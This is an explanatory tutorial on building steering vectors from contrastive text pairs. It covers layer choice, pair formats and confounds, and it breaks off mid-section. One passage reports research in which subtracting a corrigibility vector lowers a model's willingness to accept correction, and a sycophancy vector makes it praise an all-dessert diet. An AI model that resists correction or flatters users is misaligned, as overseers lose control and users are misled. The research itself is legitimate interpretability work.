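# Steering vectors from contrastive text pairs: choosing pairs and layers, and finding out what the vectors encode

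## What a steering vector is and how two sets of texts produce one

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal state as the model generates text, to shift the text towards some property, such as a cheerful tone or a tendency to agree with whatever the user claims. The usual way to make one requires no training. A researcher collects texts that have the property and comparable texts that lack it, runs both sets through the model, and records the model's internal state for each text. The vector is the average state for the first set minus the average state for the second.

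Steering is one of several ways to change the behavior of a trained model. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares it with fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights (the numbers set during training), and with prompting, which changes the input text. Steering changes the intermediate results of the model's computation and leaves the weights and input as they are. An operator can therefore switch the effect on and off, or vary its strength, without retraining the model.

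Steering vectors also interest people who study how models work. If adding a vector reliably makes a model's text more cheerful, the model's computation must respond to something along that direction. Identifying it can be much harder than making the vector.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis from Tübingen, describes how the model gets from text to a prediction. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens and gives each one a number from a fixed vocabulary, so "cat" might become 1777. A lookup table turns that number into a vector, the token's embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and a final step converts the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one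 token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer. Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta that many steering experiments use, has 32 layers, and each of its activations consists of 4,096 numbers.

Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. Both parts add their output to the existing vector and leave the old contents in place. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives it as a short formula, in which hₗ is the vector after layer l and Fₗ is the computation of that layer:

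hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Fₗ(hₗ₋₁)

The vector at the top of the stack is thus the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers.

This structure explains why an addition at one layer reaches every later one. Suppose a researcher adds a vector v, multiplied by some number α, after layer 13 of a 32-layer model. Layer 14 receives h₁₃ + αv, adds its own output to that sum and passes the total on. After the last layer the stream holds

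h₁₃ + αv + F₁₄′ + F₁₅′ + … + F₃₂′

The primes indicate that the outputs of the later layers have changed too, because each layer now receives an altered input. So αv both remains in the final sum, from which the model computes its probabilities, and changes what the later layers contribute to that sum.

Elhage and colleagues note that information stays in the residual stream unless a later layer actively deletes it, and they saw hints that some components do delete information. A steering vector can therefore fade in later layers, even though nothing in the architecture removes it automatically.

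Adding the vector at one token can also affect every later token, because attention draws on the residual stream at the current token and all preceding ones (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026). Earlier tokens and earlier layers don't change.

### The recipe

The starting material is a set of contrastive pairs. A contrastive pair consists of two texts meant to differ in one property and to match in everything else. Call the texts of pair i xᵢ⁺ (with the property) and xᵢ⁻ (without it), and let h(x) be the activation that text x produces at a chosen layer l. A text has many tokens, so the researcher must also settle which token's activation to record, or average over several. With n pairs, the steering vector is

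v = (1/n) Σ h(xᵢ⁺) − (1/n) Σ h(xᵢ⁻)

This is the difference of means. Braun points out that it equals the average of the differences within pairs, because the order of adding and subtracting doesn't change the total.

The formula does not need pairs, and the two sets can differ in size. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) applies it to such sets in models that write out long chains of reasoning. One of the target behaviors is backtracking, in which the model drops its current approach and tries another. The positive set contains the reasoning chains with backtracking, and the negative set is the whole collection. Pairs are still useful because they make it easier to keep everything except the target behavior the same.

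To steer, the researcher changes the activation at layer l for each token the model generates:

h ← h + αv

The multiplier α is the steering strength. At α = 0 the activation doesn't change, and a negative α pushes it away from the property. If the researcher has scaled v to length one, the absolute value of α is how far the activation moves. Without that scaling, α = 1 moves the activation by the distance between the two averages.

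A toy model with three numbers per activation illustrates the arithmetic. The first number rises with cheerfulness, the second with talk of food, and the third with use of the past tense.

| | Positive text | Negative text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (3, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| Pair 2 | (4, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 2) | (4, 0, 0) |
| Average | (3.5, 0.5, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | (3, 0, 0) |

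Both texts in pair 1 mention food, and both texts in pair 2 are in the past tense. Neither fact affects the vector, (3, 0, 0), because subtraction removes whatever the two texts in a pair share. We can write the activations of any pair as sᵢ + pᵢ and sᵢ + qᵢ, where sᵢ is the shared part. Their difference is pᵢ − qᵢ, however large sᵢ is and however much it varies between pairs. If the model is writing a token whose activation is (1, 2, 1), steering with α = 1 changes the activation to (4, 2, 1). The text becomes more cheerful and mentions food as much as before.

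Suppose that, in the example, the positive text of pair 1 mentions food a little more than its partner, as (3, 2, 0), and the positive text of pair 2 mentions it a little less, as (4, −1, 2). The differences are (2, 1, 0) and (4, −1, 0), and their average is still (3, 0, 0). Accidental differences like these tend to average out as the number of pairs grows. But if both positive texts mention food more than their partners, as (3, 2, 0) and (4, 1, 2), the vector becomes (3, 1, 0). Steering with it will produce more mentions of food along with more cheer, and adding a thousand pairs with the same flaw would not help. Researchers call such an unintended, systematic difference a confound.

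In real activations, single numbers rarely have a clear meaning, and the properties of interest correspond to combinations of many numbers. The cancellation is also only approximate, because a token's activation depends on the text before it, and words that both texts share can interact with words that differ between them.

Some pair designs keep this problem small. In one dataset that Braun uses, the model chooses between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars after a week. The positive and negative texts contain the same question and differ only in the final letter, A or B, which marks the chosen answer. The researcher can record the activation at that letter, so that the text before it is identical for both activations.

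### The assumption that concepts are directions

Adding the same v to every activation makes sense only if the property lies along roughly the same direction in all the contexts where the model will write, so that moving along that direction always means more of the property. The general claim that models represent concepts this way is the linear representation hypothesis. It goes back to work on word embeddings in the early 2010s, in which the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", was near the vector for "queen".

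Steering assumes that the linear representation hypothesis holds. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 new papers using the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and found that many of them take the hypothesis for granted to justify their methods. The survey distinguishes a strong version, in which all of a network's features are linear directions, from a weak version, in which some are. Known counterexamples contradict the strong version. The weak version is hard to refute, but little follows from it. Finding a clean direction for sentiment in one model is no evidence that irony has one, or that sentiment has one in another model. Lee and colleagues also note that the best-known theoretical arguments for linearity cover only the last layer, whereas steering is usually applied in the middle layers.

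Ostermann and colleagues argue, more modestly, that approximate linear structure is common and stable enough to make steering useful, though it may fail for particular tasks, layers or models. That seems the right reading of the evidence so far, so each new concept needs its own test.

The choice of concept can decide the outcome of such a test. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of Othello games. Researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from activations, to distinguish black pieces from white ones, but the probes reached only 62–75% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 99% when trained to distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's. The model held the information in a linear form, but organized by player and opponent rather than by color. Someone who builds contrastive pairs likewise risks contrasting two things that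 the model does not represent separately.

Other concepts have a shape that a straight line fits badly. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the activations for each of the seven answers. The averages lay in calendar order around a loop. When they moved activations along the straight line from one day to another, probability jumped between days that are not neighbors, and near the midpoint unrelated tokens sometimes received more probability than any single day. When they followed the loop instead, the model's answer passed smoothly through the days in between. Researchers still disagree about the exact geometry of the weekdays, as the title of *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) indicates.

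Adding the difference of means between two days to the first day's average gives the second day's average, so the straight line is accurate at its ends. It is less accurate at intermediate strengths, which is a reason not to assume that half the α gives half the effect.

Directions can also interfere with one another. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) illustrates this with three independent concepts in two dimensions. Their directions cannot all be at right angles, so steering along one also changes the others. If a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, even a perfectly accurate steering vector will have some side effects.

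### How the method developed

The idea is older than large language models. By 2016, researchers working on image generators had found that shifting a model's internal variables in a particular direction could add a smile to a face.

In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) found steering vectors for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. For each target sentence, they started with a random vector and used gradient descent to adjust it step by step until adding it made the model produce that sentence, rather than computing the vector from recorded activations. This worked almost perfectly in the middle layers.

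They also averaged the optimized vectors of 100 positive restaurant reviews, subtracted the average for 100 negative ones, and added the result to the vectors of new sentences. At a multiplier of 1.5, "the desserts were very bland" became "the desserts were very tasty". Subtracting it at the same multiplier turned "the taste is excellent!" into a repetitive string about bitter taste. This method already used a difference of means, and it showed that strong steering can damage the text, but they still had to optimize each sentence's vector separately.

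*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) dropped the optimization. Its method, Activation Addition, runs two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", through the model and subtracts one set of activations from the other. It then scales the difference and adds it near the start of a new prompt. When the prompt was "I hate you because", the steered model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". With a vector for weddings added at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, more than 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it.

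With a single pair, however, every peculiarity of the two prompts ends up in the vector. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023, often cited under the name Rimsky) averaged over hundreds of pairs to reduce this noise. It used multiple-choice questions of the kind described above and added the vector at every position after the user's prompt.

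The researchers tested seven behaviors. On 50 held-out questions about corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57. Adding the vector raised this to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered it to 0.45. The results for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, were much weaker. The average probability of the sycophantic answer started at 0.63, and both adding and subtracting the vector lowered it slightly. But in free conversation, a sycophancy vector visibly changed the 7-billion-parameter model's answers. When asked about eating only dessert at every meal, the model praised the idea with the vector added and advised against it with the vector subtracted. Contrastive Activation Addition has since become a standard form of the method.

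### What the vector has captured

Subtracting one side of the pairs from the other removes what the two sides share and keeps everything that consistently separates them, whether or not the researcher had it in mind. Panickssery and colleagues were therefore only partly right in reasoning that keeping the question constant within each pair would isolate the target behavior and cancel everything else.

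In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested the method more widely, on 40 datasets and two models. On several datasets, the vector pushed almost half of the inputs in the wrong direction. Although they had balanced the data so that A and B marked the positive answer equally often, the letter that marked it for a given input often predicted how well steering would work. They concluded that in many cases the vector may not correspond to the intended concept. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) similarly note that even when a concept has a linear direction, the direction computed from a limited set of pairs may include other factors that occur alongside the concept.

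It is even less certain what a vector encodes when the pairs are whole passages and the property is hard to define. Suppose each pair describes the same evening in the same house, once plainly and once eerily. The eerie versions may use rarer words and longer sentences, borrow stock elements of horror fiction such as cellars and footsteps, or have a narrator who is unsure what happened. A vector made from these pairs could contain any mixture of these differences, and each of them could make the steered text seem eerie. Successfully steering a model to write eerie text therefore doesn't show which differences the vector has captured.

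## Choosing what the two sides of a pair contrast

Subtraction keeps every consistent difference between the two sides, so the choice of texts largely determines what a steering vector contains. Researchers use several formats, which differ in how much text the two sides share. They must also decide whether the second side shows the opposite of the property or merely lacks it.

### Short prompts

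The smallest format is a single pair of short prompts. For one of their wedding vectors, Turner and colleagues paired "I talk about weddings constantly" with "I do not talk about weddings constantly". The prompts differ only in the words "do not", and the steered model brought up weddings.

Even this pair contains an unplanned difference, because "do not" shifts the rest of the second prompt two places to the right. Turner and colleagues pad the shorter prompt at the end so that both have the same number of tokens, then subtract the activations position by position. If each word is one token, the fourth position holds "weddings" in the first prompt and "talk" in the second. "Weddings" therefore doesn't cancel there, and it may have contributed as much to the effect as the difference in meaning.

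A fixed template prevents unintended differences in grammar between the two sentences of a pair. In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) had a language model list varied subjects and inserted them into a template, which gave 100 pairs such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad". The two sentences differ only in the last word, where the researchers record the activation. If every pair ends in "happy" and "sad", though, the vector may encode the two words rather than the two moods.

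Zeng and colleagues have some evidence that a vector made from text pairs encodes more than the words in them. In models that generate both text and images, they added vectors made from text while the model was generating an image. For seven of their eight concepts, including emotion and age but not left versus right, these vectors had more than 80% of the effect of vectors made from images over some range of layers.

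No pair of sentences naturally expresses the contrast between two related words, such as "bank" and "treasury". In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) instead use prompts that ask the model to guess a word from clues. The positive prompt gives the clues money, finance, teller and account, and the negative prompt gives money, finance, bonds and reserve. The shared clues keep both prompts in the same area of meaning, and neither prompt contains the answer.

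The vectors were tested on Llama 3.1 8B with unfinished sentences, and a language model scored each completion from 0 to 2 for how far it had moved towards the target word. The average was 1.28 for sentences that already suggested the target word, 0.66 for sentences that suggested the other word, and 0.18 for unrelated sentences. A vector computed directly from the embeddings of the two words scored only 0.43 on the first kind of sentence, so the clues added something to the vector that the words alone did not provide.

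### Multiple-choice questions and the answer letter

The multiple-choice format holds more text fixed than any other format, since the two prompts differ only in the final letter. In one of Panickssery and colleagues' corrigibility questions, the user proposes changing the model to use more slang and less formal language, and asks whether the model consents. Option A is yes and option B is no, so the positive prompt ends in A and the negative prompt in B.

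According to Braun's thesis, researchers often prefer this format because it is easier to make symmetrical and makes the effect of steering easier to measure. As an example of the free-form alternative, he pairs "I am happy today because it is sunny" with "I am not happy today because it is raining". These sentences differ in mood, but also in the weather and in the word "not".

This symmetric format shows the behavior only as a choice. Neither prompt contains corrigible prose, so a vector made from these choices may not affect what the model writes. The format also doesn't fix the answer letter, which has a large effect on the activations. Panickssery and colleagues found that they could always separate the activations by letter, even when they couldn't separate them by behavior.

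Randomizing the letters removes most of this effect. Let b be the part of the difference that comes from the behavior, and a the part that comes from ending in A rather than B. When A marks the positive answer, the difference within the pair is b + a. When B marks it, the difference is b − a. If A marks the positive answer in a fraction p of the pairs, the average is

v = b + (2p − 1)a

Suppose the positive text answers A and the negative text answers B in a fraction p of the pairs, with the letters swapped in the rest, and let a be the difference in activations between answering A and answering B. If p = 1, the vector contains all of a, and steering with it pushes the model towards answering A. If p = 0.7, it still contains 0.4a, and if p = 0.5, the letter difference cancels. Tossing a coin for each of 100 pairs typically leaves about 0.1a, so it is better to have the positive text answer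 A in exactly half the pairs, chosen at random.

In some of the datasets that Tan and colleagues balanced this way, the two options are always "Yes" and "No", which creates a second confound of the same kind. For these datasets, they split the examples equally among the four combinations of letter and word.

Balancing has a limit, because the formula holds only if b is the same whichever letter marks the answer. If the model represents choosing the corrigible option differently when that option is B, the average may fit neither case well. This could explain the letter effects that Tan and colleagues still found after balancing. Their corrigibility vector worked better on questions where B was the corrigible answer, while a vector for self-awareness worked better where the positive answer was A.

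### The same content in two versions

For properties of writing, such as formality, both sides have to be written out, usually as two versions of the same content. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) gives a language model two instructions for rewriting text while preserving its meaning. One is to use a different vocabulary or register, and the other is to use the opposite kind of sentence structure.

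A rewrite that keeps the events the same can still change the style in several ways at once. For example, changing the vocabulary of "We left at dawn because the road floods by noon" could give "We departed at daybreak, as the thoroughfare is inundated by midday," which uses rarer words but is also more formal. Changing the structure could give "The road floods by noon. We left at dawn." This version has shorter sentences, but it also reverses the order of the facts and drops "because", so the reader has to infer the causal link.

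The vocabulary instruction offers contrasts such as formal and informal, technical and conversational, and poetic and plain, and lets the rewriting model choose. A researcher who wants a vector for one of these contrasts should name the contrast and the direction of the change in the instruction. Otherwise some rewrites will make a plain text poetic and others will make a poetic text plain, and the two changes will cancel in the average. Instructions for rewriting longer literary passages, such as plain and estranged versions of a scene, should also name the contrast and direction.

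### Opposed instructions

A researcher can have the model produce the two versions instead of writing them. In the persona-vector method (Chen et al., 2025), the model answers the same questions under two opposed system prompts (instructions it receives before the user's message). In *Persona Matters*, Wu and Henriksson (2026) use this method for seven traits. For optimism, they instruct the model in one system prompt that its responses "should be optimistic and highlight the potential for positive outcomes", and in the other they ask for pessimism.

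Wu and Henriksson wrote five versions of the instruction for each direction, so that the vector would depend less on any one wording, and used 20 questions per trait. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. They kept only answers that scored at least 50 on both, and computed the difference of means over those answers.

The questions need to give the trait a chance to appear. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) points out that many behaviors don't show up in neutral text. For example, a model can only refuse if someone asks for something it might refuse. The questions should also cover many subjects, as in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), to keep the vector independent of content. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses 40 questions for each of 53 traits, and writing that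 many pairs by hand would be laborious.

When system prompts tell a model to answer the same questions optimistically or pessimistically, the answers can differ in more than optimism. Optimistic answers may be longer, contain more exclamation marks or mention different facts. The system prompt is another possible confound. If it is still in the model's input when the researcher records the activations, attention can carry information from it into every token of the answer, and the vector may partly encode having been told to be optimistic. Running the finished answers through the model again without the system prompt would prevent this.

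*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* avoids differences between answers by recording the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. It uses about 50 pairs for each behavior. Each pair contains two versions of a prompt in a shared template, one with the behavior expressed and one with it suppressed. The prompt's wording matters more in this setup because it is the only visible difference between the two sides.

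Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared several of these constructions on the same questions. They used 36 multiple-choice datasets to build vectors for Llama 2 7B Chat from seven types of prompt. The types were different combinations of an answer letter at the end, an instruction to show or avoid the behavior, and five worked examples. Each vector came from 250 training examples.

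No prompt type clearly steered better than the others, but the vectors often pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86 (1 means the same direction, 0 means at right angles). Random variation in the examples can't explain these differences, because vectors from different samples of that size had a similarity above 0.99 when the prompt type was the same. The researchers suggest that a model needs different information when it is about to answer than when the answer letter is already there.

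The test covered one model and measured only which answer it chose, so it doesn't show which format is best for steering prose. But it does show that two vectors for the same behavior can work equally well and still have little in common.

### A collection against general text

Some properties come with plenty of examples but no obvious counterpart. A researcher can easily collect fantasy stories, but what is the opposite of a fantasy story? Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, dispense with pairs. They average the activations on the target texts and subtract the average on a sample of general text like the model's training data:

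v = μ_target − μ_general

The method rests on the observation that a model's activations do not spread evenly around zero. They share a large common offset, whatever the text is about. Jorgensen and colleagues therefore treat each activation from the target texts as a sum of three parts:

xᵢ = cᵢf + b + nᵢ

Here f is the direction of the property, cᵢ is how strongly it is present, b is the common offset, and nᵢ is everything specific to that activation. If the nᵢ are independent and average to zero, the mean over the target texts approaches c·f + b, where c is the average of the cᵢ. The mean over general text is approximately b. Subtracting it from the target mean leaves approximately c·f, which has the direction f.

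Without the subtraction, b dominates the vector. Jorgensen and colleagues measured the effect of the subtraction with vectors meant to make GPT-J-6B carry out simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. Over six tasks, steering at layer 15 gave the right answer 29.2% of the time with the plain average and 45.7% with the centered one. Centering did not help at every layer.

They also compared the method with a pair of short prompts, "Love" and "Hate", by having GPT-2 Small continue toxic comments. A vector from a collection of "loving" texts made the continuations less toxic and more positive than the vector from the two prompts did. A collection of non-toxic comments also lowered toxicity but hardly made the text more positive. The method also works for story genres, whose opposites are hard to name.

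The weak point is that the peculiarities do not average out if the target texts have something else in common, such as a recurring topic. GPT-3.5 wrote the "loving" texts, for example, so the vector could encode that model's writing style along with affection. In a matched pair, such shared features would cancel, but here only those also found in general text do. A reference closer to the target texts removes more of them. Venhoff and colleagues used a closer reference for their backtracking vector, with reasoning chains on both sides.

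### The opposite or the absence of a property

General text is one example of a reference that lacks the property without showing its opposite. The alternative is to contrast happy texts with sad ones, or corrigible answers with incorrigible ones. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, write the two vectors as

v_opposite = μ₊ − μ₋

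v_absence = μ₊ − μ₀

where μ₊ is the average activation for texts with the property, μ₋ the average for texts with its opposite, and μ₀ the average for texts with neither. They call the first comparison bipolar and the second unipolar. The terms are not stable: Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, an earlier paper, had described steering with μ₊ − μ₋ as unipolar. It is safer to check the formula than to rely on the name.

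"This film is wonderful" and "This film is awful" express opposite opinions, whereas "This film lasts two hours" expresses none. A toy model shows why the choice of contrast matters. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, the first representing how favorable the text is and the second how opinionated it is.

| | Favorable | Opinionated |
|---|---|---|
| Wonderful (μ₊) | 3 | 2 |
| Awful (μ₋) | −3 | 2 |
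| Two hours (μ₀) | 0 | 0 |
| v_opposite | 6 | 0 |
| v_absence | 3 | 2 |

Favorable and unfavorable texts are equally opinionated, so opinionatedness cancels in v_opposite, the favorable average minus the unfavorable one. It remains in v_absence, the favorable average minus the neutral one, so adding v_absence makes text both more favorable and more opinionated. The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.83. They point in the same direction only if the neutral average lies on the line through the favorable and unfavorable averages, which isn't guaranteed.

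The difference matters more when the researcher subtracts the vector. Subtracting v_opposite from the "wonderful" average gives the "awful" one. Subtracting v_absence gives only the neutral average, and going further in that direction gives (−3, −2), a text that is unfavorable yet less opinionated than a statement of the running time.

The reference text in a pair can also lack the concept in different ways. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues wrote sentences on 24 topics for each of three concepts: sentiment, political stance and expressions of depression. One topic is a film, for which they wrote two neutral sentences, "I watched the film in the evening" and "I had no strong feelings about the film". The second mentions feelings, so using it as the reference would tend to cancel that subject out of the vector. For depression, one reference describes hobbies as about as interesting as before,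 and another explicitly denies a loss of interest. A third describes delight in the hobbies, which is closer to the opposite of the symptom than to its absence.

To compare the references, the researchers moved activations from five models the same distance along each vector. They scored the results with a classifier trained to distinguish the property from its opposite. On sentences that had the property, v_opposite raised the standardized score by 0.29 on average, and v_absence by 0.055. The test favors v_opposite because the classifier was trained on the same contrast, but it still shows that much of v_absence lies outside the direction between the two opposites.

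A further experiment replaced the single vector with conceptors, which are filters that keep several directions at different strengths. The aim was to push each activation further in the direction it already leaned, making favorable sentences more favorable and unfavorable ones more unfavorable. Filters built from opposites strengthened both sides in all 30 conditions, and filters built from presence and absence did so in 7. These results concern altered activations and the classifier's scores, so they don't show how large the difference would be in generated text.

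An opposite is the better reference for steering both ways along a scale, such as from pessimistic to optimistic. A neutral reference suits a property that is either present or absent. For example, Turner and colleagues made a wedding vector by subtracting the activations for an empty prompt from those for the word "weddings", since weddings have no opposite. Neutral texts should share as much as possible with the positive ones.

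### Handwritten, generated and natural texts

Panickssery and colleagues took most of their questions from a dataset written by people at Anthropic, and used GPT-4 to generate the questions about refusal and hallucination. A person who writes a pair can decide what should stay the same on both sides and notice when something else has changed. But writing hundreds of pairs for every new concept is slow, and one writer's habits may recur in all of them.

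Language models can supply pairs in much larger numbers. Tan and colleagues, for instance, drew on datasets with 1,000 generated questions for each behavior. Generated pairs need checking, though. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o produce 500 pairs of clue lists for each pair of words, and only about 130 passed their four filters:

- The first filter removed pairs that gave the answer away, used vague clues such as "thing", or differed in length by more than two tokens.
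- In the second, GPT-4o checked the pairs for faults such as shared clues that did not fit both words.
- The third trained a classifier on the model's activations and removed pairs if it could not tell the two sides apart well enough.
- The fourth merged near-duplicates.

Passing the third filter shows that the two lists differ in the model's activations, but not that they differ in the intended way, because the classifier can use any difference between them.

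Natural texts, such as reviews and tweets, have the variety of real language, and nobody wrote them to illustrate a concept, but they rarely come in matched pairs. For example, the Amazon reviews that Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues use include "Battery life is also great!" on the positive side and "Awkward to use and unreliable" on the negative side. The longest film review they use has 61 words, while the longest sentence in the set written for the three concepts has 16. Researchers who use natural texts rely on such differences in content and length averaging out.

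Taking the two sides of a pair from different sources is riskier than taking both from any one source. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) contrasts human-written texts with versions machine-translated into another language and back, to make a vector for the difference between human and synthetic writing. If the positive texts come from novels and a model writes the negative ones, the vector will also encode some of that difference unintentionally.

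No one seems to have directly compared the three sources on the same property. For a property of style, it is reasonable to have one model write both versions of each text from the same outline, filter the results automatically, and then have a person read a sample.

### A checklist for writing a pair

Suppose a researcher wants a vector for formality and pairs an email to a client about a late delivery with a text message to a friend about a party. The pair does contrast formal with informal language, but it also contrasts work with leisure, clients with friends, and long texts with short ones. A better pair is "Please be advised that your parcel will arrive on Friday" and "Hey, just so you know, your parcel's coming on Friday". Before using a pair, the researcher can check five points:

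- Both texts have the same topic, including the people, objects and events they mention.
- They have about the same length in tokens, and the words they share come in the same places as far as possible.
- They have the same format, for example two emails or two answers to one question, with similar punctuation and layout.
- The same speaker addresses the same listener in both, and the same person or model wrote both.
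- One short sentence can state the difference, including what the second text has instead of the property: "The first is formal and the second is casual." If the sentence has to list several differences, the vector will probably contain all of them.

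## Unintended differences between the two sides and how to remove them

Even a careful writer of pairs will let some confounds through, and collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't remove them.

### Target, confound and noise

The difference between the two activations in pair i is a sum of three parts:

dᵢ = t + c + εᵢ

The target t is the difference that the researcher wants. The confound c is an unintended difference that recurs in every pair. The noise εᵢ is whatever is peculiar to pair i, and it averages to zero over many pairs. The difference of means over n pairs is therefore

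v = t + c + (1/n) Σ εᵢ

The last term shrinks as n grows. The confound stays whole, because the average of n copies of c is c.

In the earlier model with three numbers per activation (cheerfulness, food and past tense), the intended vector was (3, 0, 0). If every positive text also shifts the activation by 2 on the food axis, the vector becomes (3, 2, 0). Although its cosine similarity with the intended direction is 3/√(3² + 2²) = 0.83, steering with it adds two units of food for every three of cheerfulness. If the researcher scales it to length one and steers with α = 3, cheerfulness rises by 2.5 instead of 3, and food rises by 1.7.

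A confound needn't appear in every pair. Suppose a topic shifts the activation by g and occurs in a fraction p₊ of the positive texts and p₋ of the negative ones. Its contribution to the vector is

c = (p₊ − p₋) g

If a fraction p₊ = 0.9 of the positive texts and p₋ = 0.2 of the negative ones mention food, the vector contains p₊ − p₋ = 0.7 times the food direction. The earlier formula for answer letters is the special case where p₋ = 1 − p₊.

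The activations alone don't show how v divides into t and c. The vector (3, 2, 0) could also represent cheerful talk about food, with no confound. Every remedy therefore needs information from outside the pairs, either about what the confound is or about how other texts vary.

The formula also assumes that t is the same in every pair. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) examines this assumption by combining five pairs of prompts with 100 questions and splitting the variation in the differences into an effect of the prompt template and an effect of the question. If the effect of the question is large, the concept's direction changes from one question to the next, and no single vector will work for all of them, even after confounds are removed.

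### Common confounds

Topic can be a confound, and it includes who the text is about. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives an example from image generation. If the pairs for age contrast a young woman with an old man, the vector changes both the age and the gender of the person in the picture.

The two sides often differ in length and elaborateness too. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* measured how steering towards each of about 50 behaviors affected all 67 behaviors in its list. In each of three models, a single pattern explained about 64% of the variation in these effects, with steering making answers either more elaborate in several ways at once or more terse. Response length accounted for at most 19% of the side effects, so the pattern involves more than word count. The pattern may arise because the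 prompts expressing a behavior tended to be more elaborate than those suppressing it. The models may also link these behaviors internally, in which case better pairs would not help much.

Formatting covers lists, headings, punctuation and layout. A format that both sides share cancels in the subtraction, but it can still cause problems if the steered model has to write in a different format. *AmbiSteer* (2026), which steers models that read images to handle ambiguous questions better, notes this problem with multiple-choice pairs.

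Register, the level and manner of language, tends to change along with other properties of prose, as in the earlier example of plain and eerie passages.

The answer label is a confound when correct runs mostly share one label. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) studied models that almost always answered "entailment" when asked whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. On the contradictions, the correct runs were almost always those in which the model answered "contradiction", so a vector computed from correct minus incorrect runs should largely encode that label, whether or not it also encodes better reasoning.

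Some confounds can't be found by reading the texts. One is the probability the model assigns to each answer, which Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*. They computed vectors from correct minus wrong answers, once from questions on which the model favored the correct answer and once from questions on which it favored the wrong one. The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions when plotted on shared axes. If the first vector is t + c and the second is t − c, where t represents correctness and c the model's preference, this can happen only if c is much larger than t. In Gemma 3 4B, one of the models they tested, a vector built to favor correct answers favored whichever answer the model already preferred, even when that answer was wrong.

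### Content pollution in style vectors

A style vector should change how a text is written without changing its content. In *Causal-Steer*, Wang, Yao and Chen (2026) call the failure to separate the two "content pollution". If the two versions of a text don't match exactly in content, their difference includes a change in meaning as well as style, and the vector works less well on other subjects.

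The earlier pair of a work email and a message about a party is an extreme case of unintended differences. Rewriting the same text in two styles reduces these differences but may not remove them, since a formal rewrite might drop jokes or spell out what the casual version leaves implicit.

Wang, Yao and Chen avoid paired texts altogether. They train a small set of extra weights on texts in one style, then run the same input through the model with and without those weights:

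difference = activation with the extra weights − activation without them

Both runs start from the same input, so subtracting one from the other cancels the input's content. The researchers model the remaining difference as a shared style vector plus content noise that varies from text to text. To reduce the noise, they keep only the eight directions that explain most of the variation among the differences, and combine the differences with a kind of median, which is less sensitive to outliers than an average.

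In one test, Qwen2.5 7B was steered towards more complex explanations. A language model rated the explanations 8.42 out of 10 for difficulty and 8.59 for scientific accuracy. The scores were 7.90 and 7.95 when the with-and-without comparison was left out, so the comparison helped, though the simpler version already worked fairly well.

Training can still introduce a confound. If all the formal texts come from banks, the extra weights may push the model towards finance as well as formality, and this push will appear in every difference. The training objective pulls formal texts together and pushes informal ones away, which should make the weights insensitive to content, but only if the formal texts cover many subjects and the informal texts cover the same ones.

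### A deliberately planted topic

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced a confound to measure how much harm it did. They used ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark whose concepts include dog training and references to islands. They sorted the instructions into five topic clusters and built two datasets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, while the other took about 90% of its examples from a single cluster.

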